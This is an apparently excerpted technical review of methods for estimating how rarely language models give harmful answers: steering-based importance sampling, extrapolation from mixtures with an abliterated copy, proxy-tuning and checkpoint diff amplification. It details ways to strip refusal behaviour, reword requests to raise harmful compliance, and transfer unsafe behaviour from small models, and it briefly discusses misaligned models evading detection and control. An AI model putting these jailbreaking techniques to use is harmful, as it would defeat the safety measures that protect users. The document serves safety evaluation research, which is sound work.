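In addition to the harmful-request test, Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary questions that can elicit bad behavior, with 20 questions for each trait. One question invited the model to agree that the nine-to-five working day is outdated. Another asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, a well-known internet hoax.

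A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence requirement excludes gibberish produced by excessive steering. At every sample size, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in these tests.

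The examples also show how much the estimates depend on the judge. One answer that received the top score for sycophancy opened by saying that many people share the user's opinion of the nine-to-five day, which some readers would call polite. A precise estimate of how often this judge would flag an answer may be a poor guide to how often a user would be misled.

### Rewording the request

Estimates that took less compute made it practical to test many versions of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to get around safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, leaving 309 requests.

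Rewording a question often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a question about demeaning someone because of their gender, the worst rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure deserves little trust, since checking it would take hundreds of billions of ordinary samples. An estimate that small could also mean the proposal had missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to give a harmful answer.

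Ordinary sampling gives firmer evidence. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

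These figures compare one original with the worst of 25 alternatives, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. Some rewordings also make the request sound more innocent, so part of the effect may come from hiding the user's intent. For example, one drops the user's admission of wanting to trick a shop, and another describes spying on people as monitoring them. Still, a developer who tests only one wording could easily conclude that a model is safe on a topic where many users will get harmful answers.

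### Predicting the risk of unseen requests

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. Angell and colleagues use the spread of estimates across tested requests to predict the worst case among new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of tested requests whose probability of harm is no higher than a threshold τ. If n new requests come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

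1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of tested requests exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will.

Earlier forecasting work by Jones and colleagues needed the same kind of input. They thought estimating the probability of any harmful answer would take too much computation, so they used the probability of a specific answer written in advance. That can badly understate the risk, because a model can give the same harmful information in many wordings. Importance sampling estimates the total probability of all the answers that the judge would call harmful.

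To test the predictions, Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 reworded requests, used a random 30% for estimation and predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate at several thresholds. But a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both sets, so the held-out requests were very similar to those used for estimation. A harder test would hold out whole topics.

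The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the riskiest request in the evaluation set. If no tested request exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, even for a billion new requests. Extrapolating requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to do this, but Angell and colleagues don't rely on it in their test.

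### Limits of the method

Activation steering needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models, though the developers can. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might need only output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. The prompted distribution in BLOOM-WILT already needs no more than that, but using it here would require reweighting and removing the naturalness floor.

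A single steering vector may also be too crude to copy a model's failures closely. Yang and colleagues tested this by estimating the probability that GPT-2 writes a particular token somewhere in 50 tokens of text, an artificial problem with known answers. For probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, a steering vector tuned by the cross-entropy method was not measurably better than plain sampling. Changing the model's weights greatly reduced the number of samples needed, but it required training. They did not test the method of Angell and colleagues, which derives its vector from examples of the behaviour, and producing one token is much simpler than producing a harmful answer.

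Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would call the target's answers harmful, so the judge's errors, including false alarms, remain in the estimate. Reweighting also makes false alarms more disruptive. In the three-continuation example, a refusal drawn from the equal average has a weight of 0.98 / 0.54, or about 1.8, while a real "comply" has a weight of 0.0029. One refusal that the judge wrongly flags therefore counts as much as 635 harmful answers. An evaluator can catch many of these errors by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights. Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to find, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that evades detection.

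The experiments used only single questions and models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues give formulas for longer interactions but did not test them. In a conversation with a simulated user, the weight is the product of the ratios from all the model's replies, and the user's messages cancel because the same simulator writes them in both cases. For a reasoning model, the weight must cover both the reasoning and the answer, which may add thousands of tokens to the product. Switching back to the target early would keep the weights manageable, but the steered opening would then have to influence an answer that comes thousands of tokens later.

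## A less safe copy mixed in by degrees

Pernice and Aranguri mix the target model with a less safe copy, measure how often several of the mixtures comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate the trend back to the target. This method, which they call logit path extrapolation, avoids the weights that make importance sampling unreliable on long answers.

### The copy and the mixture

Their experiment targets Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters. The less safe copy is an "abliterated" version of the same model, which lacks the refusal direction. Abliteration changes the model permanently, whereas Angell and colleagues remove part of a similar direction from the activations while the model runs. Developers often have other suitable copies, such as versions saved before safety training finished, and some defenders deliberately tune a copy on harmful text so that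 they can subtract it.

At each token, the program runs both models on the same text and combines their logits:

mixed logit = α · (target's logit) + (1 − α) · (copy's logit).

At α = 1 the mixture is the target model, and at α = 0 it is the abliterated copy. The program draws a token from the mixture, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The diff amplification method from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, uses the same kind of sum but goes beyond one of the two models instead of staying between them.

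### Following the trend back to the target

For each request, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and draw 10 answers. Lower α by 0.05 at a time until at least half of the answers comply.
2. Go back towards the target from that point, drawing a larger batch at each mixture. The batches in the experiments ranged from 13 to 100 answers.
3. Stop at the first mixture that produces no compliant answers.
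4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using rates below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search in step 1 stops at α = 0.60 and the larger batches give these results.

| Weight on the target, α | Compliant answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 48 |
| 0.65 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

The rate falls by a factor of four at each step. The target is six steps beyond α = 0.70, so the estimate is 0.03 / 4^6, or about 7 in a million. The search used 80 answers and the batches used 400, whereas direct sampling would need about 137,000 answers to produce one compliant answer on average.

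Small changes in the counts have a large effect on the estimate over that distance. If the mixture at 0.70 had produced five compliant answers instead of three, the fitted line would give 52 in a million. With two compliant answers, it would give 1.5 in a million. Counts of two, three and five are all quite likely when the true rate is 3%.

The stopping rule also biases the estimate. If the trend continued, the true rate at α = 0.75 would be 0.75%, and a batch of 100 would contain at least one compliant answer about half the time. The fit would then include that mixture with a recorded rate of at least 1%, which is above the true rate. A single compliant answer would nearly double the estimate, to 14 in a million.

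### Thirty times fewer samples

Pernice and Aranguri tested one behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. They took the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and kept those that Qwen 3 4B refused in all 100 attempts. They then drew 100,000 answers to each request and divided the requests into those with at least one compliant answer and those with none. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal.

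The test was whether an estimate from far fewer answers could tell the two groups apart. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, with ties counting half. With 100 answers per mixture throughout, extrapolation matched direct sampling's AUROC with 20 times fewer answers. Reducing the search to 10 answers per mixture raised that factor to 28, and the best setting reached 30. Each mixed answer requires running two models of the same size, so the reduction in computation is closer to a factor of 15.

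AUROC measures only how well a method ranks the requests. A method that overestimated every rate tenfold would get the same score, so this result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. The groups are also uncertain at the boundary, because a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no compliant answers in 100,000. One refusal that the judge mistakes for compliance is enough to put a request in the wrong group. The comparison slightly favors direct sampling. The simulation draws its results from the observed rates, so a request in the second group can never produce a false alarm.

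Extrapolation also beat a weak form of importance sampling. Pernice and Aranguri drew every sample from the fully abliterated copy, whereas Angell and colleagues tune their proposal distribution to stay close to the target.

### Why the line is nearly straight, and where it bends

The method depends on the logarithm of the compliance rate changing almost linearly with α. Pernice and Aranguri observed this for rates below 50%. They present it as an empirical finding that may fail in other settings.

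The arithmetic for a single token makes the pattern plausible. Suppose the model's first token determines whether it refuses or complies, and let P be the probability of complying. Both logits change linearly with α, so the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), are exactly linear in α. When P is small, the log-odds are almost equal to log P. As P approaches 1, log P levels off, and a line fitted to rates in that range would be too flat.

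Real answers can comply in many ways over hundreds of tokens, and their total probability need not follow a straight line. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work out how it bends. Let g be the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the mixing weight. The slope of log P is the average of g over failing answers, and its curvature is

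(variance of g) − (average of v),

again over failing answers. Here v measures how much the gap between the two models' log-probabilities varies among the possible next tokens, added up over the whole answer.

When some kinds of failure respond to mixing much more than others, the variance of g is large and the line's estimate is too low. This is why the line misses the target's more common insult in the "numbskull" and "buffoon" example. When v is larger, as it is near saturation (where almost every answer fails), the estimate is too high.

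The error from curvature grows with the square of the distance. If the curvature is constant, a twofold error at one distance becomes a sixteenfold error at twice that distance. The curvature can be estimated where failures are common, but it may differ closer to the target.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tested extrapolation against directly measured rates, which the AUROC comparison did not do. Their work isn't fully independent, since Pernice and Aranguri contributed to its early stages. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then shifted its logits back towards and past the less secure version until mistakes were common. In one task, the model had to compare two secret tokens, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality check, whose running time can leak information.

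On that task, a line fitted to four mixtures came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct measurements for both versions of the model, using 87 times fewer answers. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute this accuracy partly to luck, because the same line already missed the measured rates at two stronger mixtures. Across 32 failure rates, a four-mixture fit with 1,024 answers in total was off by a median factor of 2.11.

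Their own method, ALE, reduced this to 1.35 with the same number of judged answers. It takes a single batch from one mixture and averages g over the failures to get the slope, so it doesn't need to compare noisy counts from several mixtures. It chooses the mixture using unjudged samples, which add to the computation. In the full evaluation, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

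One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. In another task, 698 of the 1,024 sampled answers failed, and extrapolating from that batch would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the batch fails, but Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after seeing the direct measurements for that task. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model, so they are limited evidence about longer harmful answers.

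### Counting failures without weighing them

Extrapolating along a fitted line requires only the number of failures at each mixture. Because it doesn't use the probability of a whole answer, long answers don't cause problems with importance weights. The evaluator still needs both models' logits to generate the text.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest, but have not tried, using this to test whole evaluation pipelines. For example, an automated attacker might hold a conversation with the model and try many approaches, and the pipeline would record only whether any of them produced a harmful answer. The evaluator would run the pipeline on several mixtures and extend the trend to the target. Repeated attempts would make the results saturate sooner, so the fit would have to use mixtures closer to the target.

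The drawback is that the estimate may be biased. Drawing more answers makes each measured rate more precise but doesn't correct for a curved trend. Importance sampling is unbiased if its proposal can produce every relevant failure. Liu and colleagues prove that their method of copying promising unfinished answers is unbiased however it groups those answers.

An unbiased method can still be badly wrong in a single run. In an encryption task, Reichherzer and colleagues directly measured a failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. None of the failing programs they found this way appeared among the failures they sampled from the mixtures. Reweighting ALE's batch gave an estimate 77 times too low, while extrapolating from the same batch gave one 31% too high.

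Reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation where the mixtures produced nearly all the target's failing programs. It was also more accurate on short expressions when Reichherzer and colleagues used a judged pilot sample to choose the proposal. Its median error was then a factor of 1.19, against 1.36 for extrapolation, but it used about four times as many judged answers. Extrapolation beat importance sampling in Pernice and Aranguri's test, but it may not do so when the proposal is well chosen.

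Agreement between extrapolation and the direct measurement can also be misleading. In a task that involved reading an uploaded file, extrapolation came within 14% of the direct measurement for one version of the model. But that measurement was based on five failures in 50,000 answers, and none of those programs appeared in the samples from the mixtures. All five used the safe file-reading function and failed the security test only because they didn't handle an error. The estimate was close to the benchmark's failure rate but gave little information about how often the model wrote exploitable code.

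### When one extreme logit dominates

A reader who commented on Pernice and Aranguri's work objected that a single extreme logit in the unsafe copy can dominate the mixture. If the target's odds on a harmful token are a million to one against and the copy's are a million to one in favour, an equal logit mixture gives even odds. If the copy's odds are a trillion to one in favour, the mixture gives a thousand to one in favour. Logits have no upper limit, so a large enough one can outweigh the target even when the copy has very little weight.

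This also affects extrapolation. If the copy's logit were high enough to give even odds at α = 0.90, the probability would fall to about one in a thousand at α = 0.95 and one in a million at α = 1. With steps of 0.05 and batches of 100, the evaluator would see almost no intermediate rates between saturation and zero. When fewer than two mixtures produce a compliant answer, Pernice and Aranguri's program assigns a default probability of one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1% of requests in their experiments, so extreme logits were probably not a common problem with the abliterated copy.

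The objection matters more if someone trains the unsafe copy to make failures as common as possible in the mixture. The copy could learn to raise one logit enormously, even for a failure that the target almost never produces. The commenter was more broadly interested in AI control, where developers try to use a model safely even though it may be working against them. A mixing method for that purpose has to work even when a model deliberately produces extreme logits.

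The proposed remedy caps each token's probability at c times the target's. At each step, the program starts with the unsafe copy's probabilities, lowers any above the cap, and redistributes the excess among the other tokens. With c = 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 under the target can't go above 0.002. Suppose the target outputs "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Doubling both rates would add one "numbskull" per million answers but ten "buffoons", so training the copy under the cap would favour the target's more common failure.

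The cap also limits how much more likely any outcome can become over a whole answer, but this limit is the product of the caps at each token, so it soon becomes too large to be useful. The commenter therefore suggested fixing the total limit and setting the cap separately at each token, allowing a higher cap only where it helps to cause a failure. A total limit of 1,024 would allow ten tokens with a cap of 2, after which the program would sample from the target alone.

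Pernice and Aranguri replied that this was closer to importance sampling than to extrapolation, because it is a way of choosing a distribution to sample from. Even in importance sampling, the cap wouldn't prevent very large weights, which arise when the mixture makes an answer less likely than the target does. The commenter thought it might help extrapolation too, but wasn't sure that the trend would stay linear under a cap.

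## Transferring a small model's logit difference to a large model

Pernice and Aranguri needed a less safe, full-size copy of their target model. Producing one by further training takes a lot of compute when the target has tens of billions of parameters, and it requires access to the weights. Proxy-tuning gets a similar effect by taking the difference between a small model's logits before and after tuning and adding it to the large model's logits at every token.

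Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* for a benign purpose, which was to make large untuned models follow instructions without training them. The formula is

combined logit = large untuned + small tuned − small untuned.

This is the sum from *DExperts*, with the small tuned model as the expert and the small untuned model as the anti-expert. The difference between the two small models' logits can be multiplied by an optional strength, which is 1 in the main experiments.

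### A three-token example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three next tokens are possible. One of them is "What", because untuned models often continue a question with another question. The logits are invented.

| Next token | Large untuned | Small tuned | Small untuned | Combined logit | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.867 |
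| Sydney | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.117 |
| What | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.016 |

On its own, the large untuned model puts 71% probability on "What", which doesn't answer the question, and the small tuned model puts 71% on "Sydney", which is wrong. Tuning raised the small model's logits for "Canberra" and "Sydney" by 2 each and lowered its logit for "What" by 3. Adding these changes to the large model's logits makes it answer the question while still preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney".

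The same sum can be grouped differently:

combined logit = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned).

The bracketed term is now the effect of larger pre-training. It adds 2 to the logit for "Canberra", subtracts 1 from the logit for "Sydney" and leaves "What" unchanged. On this reading, the small tuned model can already answer questions, and the bracketed term shifts its answer towards the correct city. *Contrastive Decoding* used the same kind of large-minus-small difference to improve prose.

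The example works because tuning raised both answers equally. The logit difference transfers whatever changes tuning made to the small model, including errors. If tuning had reinforced the small model's mistake, it might have raised "Sydney" by 5 instead of 2. The combined logit for "Sydney" would then be 6, and the large model would give the wrong answer 73% of the time.

### What the Llama 2 averages hide

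The main experiments used Llama 2 models from 2023, which are now dated. Liu and colleagues took the difference in logits between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions and added it to the logits of the 13B and 70B base models. Averaged over five tests, this closed 91% of the gap between the base model and Meta's chat version at 13B, and 88% at 70B.

The scores at 70B show how uneven that second average is. The last column applies the same calculation to each test.

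| Test | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 | 97% |
| Grade-school maths | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 | 53% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 65% |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 121% |

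On maths, the test that depends most on capability, proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap. The average across tests is higher because proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on open answers to misleading questions, where its answers were more often true (92.3% against 85.8%) and almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of what a model learned in pre-training, and that changing only its outputs avoids this.

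The small model also accounts for much of the improvement. By the same measure, the 7B chat model on its own would close about 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B. Proxy-tuning's 91% at 13B is therefore only slightly better than using the 7B chat model alone. The benefit of the larger model is clearer at 70B, but proxy-tuning also falls further short there. The share of the gap it closed fell from 77% at 13B to 53% at 70B on maths, and from 82% to 65% on multiple choice.

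Proxy-tuning had even more trouble with code. Liu and colleagues used a 7B model that Meta had trained further on code, and counted a problem as solved if any of 10 attempts passed the tests. On one benchmark, proxy-tuning nearly doubled the 13B base model's score, from 33.7 to 65.7, but the 7B code model scored 68.9 by itself, and direct tuning at 13B reached 78.6. On a second benchmark, even the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 50.6, below the 7B code model's 53.6. In these cases, the bracket in the regrouped formula added nothing useful to the 7B code model. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pre-training doesn't help a model that has already specialised.

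The logit difference seems to transfer a way of answering better than it transfers knowledge, and the analysis of individual tokens fits this. On misleading questions, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In maths answers, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct.

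Adding a small model's logit difference can still make very unlikely text common. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model to put its final answer after four hash symbols, more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' answers used that format, which only the small tuned model had learned. This is encouraging evidence for evaluators that a pair of small models can bring out behaviour the large model would otherwise almost never show.

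### The assumption that small and large models change alike

Proxy-tuning needs the logit difference between a tuned and an untuned large model, which nobody has computed, so it substitutes the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model, which takes less compute. The result is exact if the two differences match at every token, apart from a constant that softmax cancels. If the steering strength is adjustable, one difference only needs to be a multiple of the other. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which uses small pairs to stop a model drawing on information from after a chosen date, makes the same point. For cases where the relationship isn't linear, it offers a fallback that ignores the size of the differences and bans the tokens on which the small models diverge most. Banning tokens may suit a defender, but it breaks the support condition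 for importance sampling.

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on reinforcement learning for maths, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. It started from the idea that this training changes only a few important tokens, such as those that begin a check or a second attempt. An untuned 32B model, given its tuned version's solutions one token at a time, ranked the actual next token first about 95% of the time. If tuning changes so little, a small model might learn the same changes.

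They then added small models' logit differences to larger untuned models from the same Qwen 2.5 family. Recovery is the share of direct training's accuracy gain that the transfer reproduced, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Large untuned model | Small pair | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 7B | 83.9% |
| 32B | 14B | 84.8% |
| 32B | 7B | 63.4% |

Transfer worked well when the large model was about twice the size of the small one, and noticeably worse when it was more than four times the size. It also worked less well on harder problems. With the 14B pair, recovery on the 32B model was 95% on a standard benchmark but 62% on competition problems, where the 14B model was much weaker. Pairs at 1.5B did worse still, but their tuned model had been trained with a different prompt format, so size may not be the only reason.

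Ouyang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the logit differences of two pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Recovery was higher where similarity was higher. This is the most direct support for the assumption, though it comes from a few pairs in one model family and 50 maths solutions.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used weak models to train stronger ones and also found larger gains when the two were closer in size. Transfer can still work across a wide gap. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), a 1.5B model that had learned to reason at length improved a 32B model's performance by 21.5% in relative terms. Training the small model to correct the large one's mistakes increased the gain to 24.2%. Proxies may therefore work better when developers fit them to the target model,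 although this loses some of the convenience of using existing models.

There are several situations in which the assumption should fail:

- The tuned behaviour needs a skill that the small model lacks. Its logit difference then contains its own mistakes, as in the "Sydney" variation, and the maths results are consistent with this.
- The large model already behaves as intended. The small model's difference is sized for its own starting point, so adding it can overshoot. In the Llama 2 tests, raising the strength kept making answers more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at a strength of 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning makes a model decline more often.
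- The large model writes text that the small pair would seldom produce. The small models still have to score each next token in that unfamiliar context, and the difference between them may mean little there.

### Matching vocabularies

The sum adds logits token by token, so every model must use the same vocabulary, though they needn't belong to the same family. If "hypothesis" is a single token in one model's vocabulary and two tokens in another's, the first model has a logit with no counterpart in the second. Developers often change vocabularies between generations, which limits the choice of small models for a given target.

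Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove this requirement for models that use byte-pair encoding, the commonest way of splitting text into tokens. Their method, ByteSampler, first released in 2025, turns each model's next-token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. For each new byte, the program does the following:

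1. It lists the token sequences that could spell the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end.
2. It removes any sequence that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce.
3. It groups the remaining sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up their probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "hypot". One token sequence might continue it to "hypothesis" and another to "hypotenuse". The probability of the first counts towards "h" as the next byte, and that of the second towards "e". Every model now assigns probabilities to the same set of bytes, so the program can combine their logarithms as usual.

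Cutting text at an arbitrary point and having a model predict the next token gives poor results. After "Hello wor", the small model OLMo 2 1B gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its tokenizer never splits "world" there. After "Hello" alone, it gave " world" a probability of 0.03. ByteSampler avoids this by keeping the sequence in which " world" is a single token.

Hayase and colleagues used the method to transfer tuning from OLMo 2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different developer and vocabulary.

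| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Grade-school maths | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The combination clearly beat both of its parts on maths and general knowledge, but it only equalled the small tuned model on following instructions, so the larger model added nothing measurable there. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from direct tuning the transfer captured. The byte-level result differs from what token-level mixing would give if the vocabularies matched, because the program rescales the combined scores at every byte instead of at every token.

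### When the small model supplies the safety

Defenders can use a small model that is safer than their large one. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) is meant to transfer what other researchers call deep safety alignment, the ability to stop and refuse after starting a harmful answer. Ordinary safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens, so a model that doesn't refuse there tends to continue the harmful answer.

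They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, to recover in this way, and at first averaged its next-token probabilities with those of Llama 2 13B. No single weight worked, because a large weight on TinyLlama badly damaged the combined model's maths and a small one left it unsafe. Their formula doesn't subtract a small untuned model, so the mixture takes on TinyLlama's general weakness along with its safety. Proxy-tuning does subtract one, which would cancel much of that weakness.

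The method varies the mixing according to how much the models agree. TinyLlama drafts three tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, a technique normally used to speed up generation. After every seven tokens, the program computes the share of tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the combined distribution accepted. This match ratio tends to be high for harmless requests, where both models comply, and low for harmful ones, where TinyLlama refuses and the large model may not.

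When the ratio is high, the program chooses among tokens that both models rank highly. If none of the large model's highest-ranked tokens is among them, it uses the large model's top tokens instead, which protects skills that TinyLlama lacks. When the ratio is low, it allows the top tokens of either model, so a refusal remains possible even if the large model assigns it a very low probability. In the Llama 2 tests, the small model's weight also rose from 0.3 to 0.8.

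Wang and colleagues compared the method with training the large model directly for the same property. The harm columns show the share of harmful requests that still produced a harmful answer after a 20-token harmful opening. The Llama 3.1 test used a 1B Llama 3.2 model instead of TinyLlama.

| Large model | Harm, no defence | Harm, small model's help | Harm, direct tuning | Maths, no defence | Maths, small model's help | Maths, direct tuning |
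|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 15.9 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | not tested | 32.3 | 26.5 | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 24.6 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 81.8 | 75.2 | 10.3 |

The small model provided most of the safety that direct tuning did, and more on Vicuna. It also reduced maths ability less wherever the two can be compared. But part of that advantage may come from a poor tuning recipe, since careful safety training should cause a far smaller drop in maths score than the one from 81.8 to 10.3.

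The method also added few unnecessary refusals. According to an automated judge, Llama 2 7B refused 20.0% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions without the defence, 20.8% with it and 29.6% after direct tuning.

Mismatched models remained a problem. Against one automated jailbreak, Vicuna steered with TinyLlama still gave harmful answers 18% of the time, compared with 2% after direct tuning. Wang and colleagues think the two models' very different conversational styles may be the cause, since they would make the models' outputs differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

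### Building an unsafe version of a large model

The direction of the transfer depends only on how the small models differ. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (ICML 2025) showed that this kind of transfer can carry unsafe behaviour from small models to a larger safety-tuned one.

Evaluators can therefore use a small pair to supply the unsafe distribution for a target they lack the resources to tune. They only have to make a small model less safe, and a small model is less dangerous if it leaks. They can reuse the pair for any target with a compatible vocabulary, although they have to run two extra models for each generated token. The combined system has the large model's abilities, so its outputs need the same protection as those of an unsafe copy of the large model.

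The sum works with the estimation methods already described. A strength of zero gives the target model, and raising the strength makes its outputs steadily more harmful. An evaluator could use the sum as a proposal distribution for importance sampling, or measure failures at several strengths and extrapolate back to zero. Pernice and Aranguri tested extrapolation only with a full-size copy, so an evaluator would need to check the trend again with a pair of small models.

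Liu and colleagues wanted to add everything that instruction tuning does, but an evaluator wants to change only safety. Subtracting a small chat model from a small base model would remove the target's ability to hold a conversation along with its caution. Two small chat models that differ only in safety would be a better pair, for the same reason that *DExperts* worked better with both of its experts.

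Limited access to the large model can also be a problem. Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 through an interface that returned log-probabilities for only five tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer. They could therefore test it only on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on four-option questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. An evaluator facing the same restrictions couldn't use the method to generate a harmful answer longer than one token.

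It is unclear whether the failures would be the target's own. The large model's logits are still in the sum, so its knowledge and much of its wording carry over. But the small pair determines which failures become more likely, and it can only promote those it has learned. Willingness to comply is a promising candidate for transfer because it shows mainly in how an answer begins, and proxy-tuning changed the earliest tokens most often. Strategic deception is a poor candidate because a small model that can't plan a deception can't provide a useful logit difference, even if the target is capable of one.

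Related models may fail in similar ways. *CritICL* (2026) observed consistent reasoning failures across sizes within a family, and offers the plausible hypothesis that shared architecture, training data and tuning methods partly explain them. Its evidence concerns reasoning mistakes, not harmful behaviour. If the hypothesis extends to safety, an evaluator should prefer a pair from the target's own family, even though ByteSampler makes pairs from other families usable.

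In the BLOOM-WILT experiments, taking the prompted probabilities from a smaller Qwen model made failures harder to find. Skapars and Manino added those probabilities without subtracting the small model's ordinary ones, so they didn't test the difference between the two. Their result still shows that the proxy can cause low scores. If a search using a proxy-built distribution finds few failures, the target may be safe, or the small model's change may not have transferred.

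Measuring the similarity of the logit differences, as Ouyang and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations, but it requires a tuned version of the large model, which the evaluator is trying to avoid making. Making an unsafe copy of an intermediate-size model takes less compute, and the evaluator can then check whether the small pair reproduces that copy's failures. If transfer already fails between 1B and 8B, a low score at 70B is very weak evidence about the target.

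## Contrasting a model with its earlier checkpoint: diff amplification and emulated disalignment

Developers usually have a checkpoint of the target model from before its latest round of tuning. The two versions are the same size and usually share a vocabulary, and their logits differ only because of what that round changed. Amplifying the difference exaggerates the effects of that training, including unintended ones. Unlike building a prompt or a steering vector, this method doesn't require a description or examples of the failure, so it can reveal problems the evaluator didn't think to look for.

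### What the difference between checkpoints measures

In reinforcement learning, a common form of tuning, a reward function scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its earlier checkpoint. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the quantity that this training tries to maximise. For a single prompt, it is

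(average reward) − β · KL(tuned model ‖ earlier checkpoint).

The second term is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence from the checkpoint.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used this objective to explain what the difference between two checkpoints contains. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, p₀(y) the earlier checkpoint's probability of that answer, and p(y) the tuned model's. The argument has four steps:

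1. Written as a sum over answers, the objective is Σ p(y) · [r(y) − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y))].
2. Define a new distribution, p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z. Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rewriting the reward in terms of p\* turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. The best possible tuned model is therefore p\*.

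Taking logarithms of the definition in step 2 gives

β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)) = r(y) − β · log Z.

So the log-probability ratio, multiplied by β, is the reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. The constant cancels when both answers are to the same prompt, so the ratio can rank those answers by reward, but not answers to different prompts.

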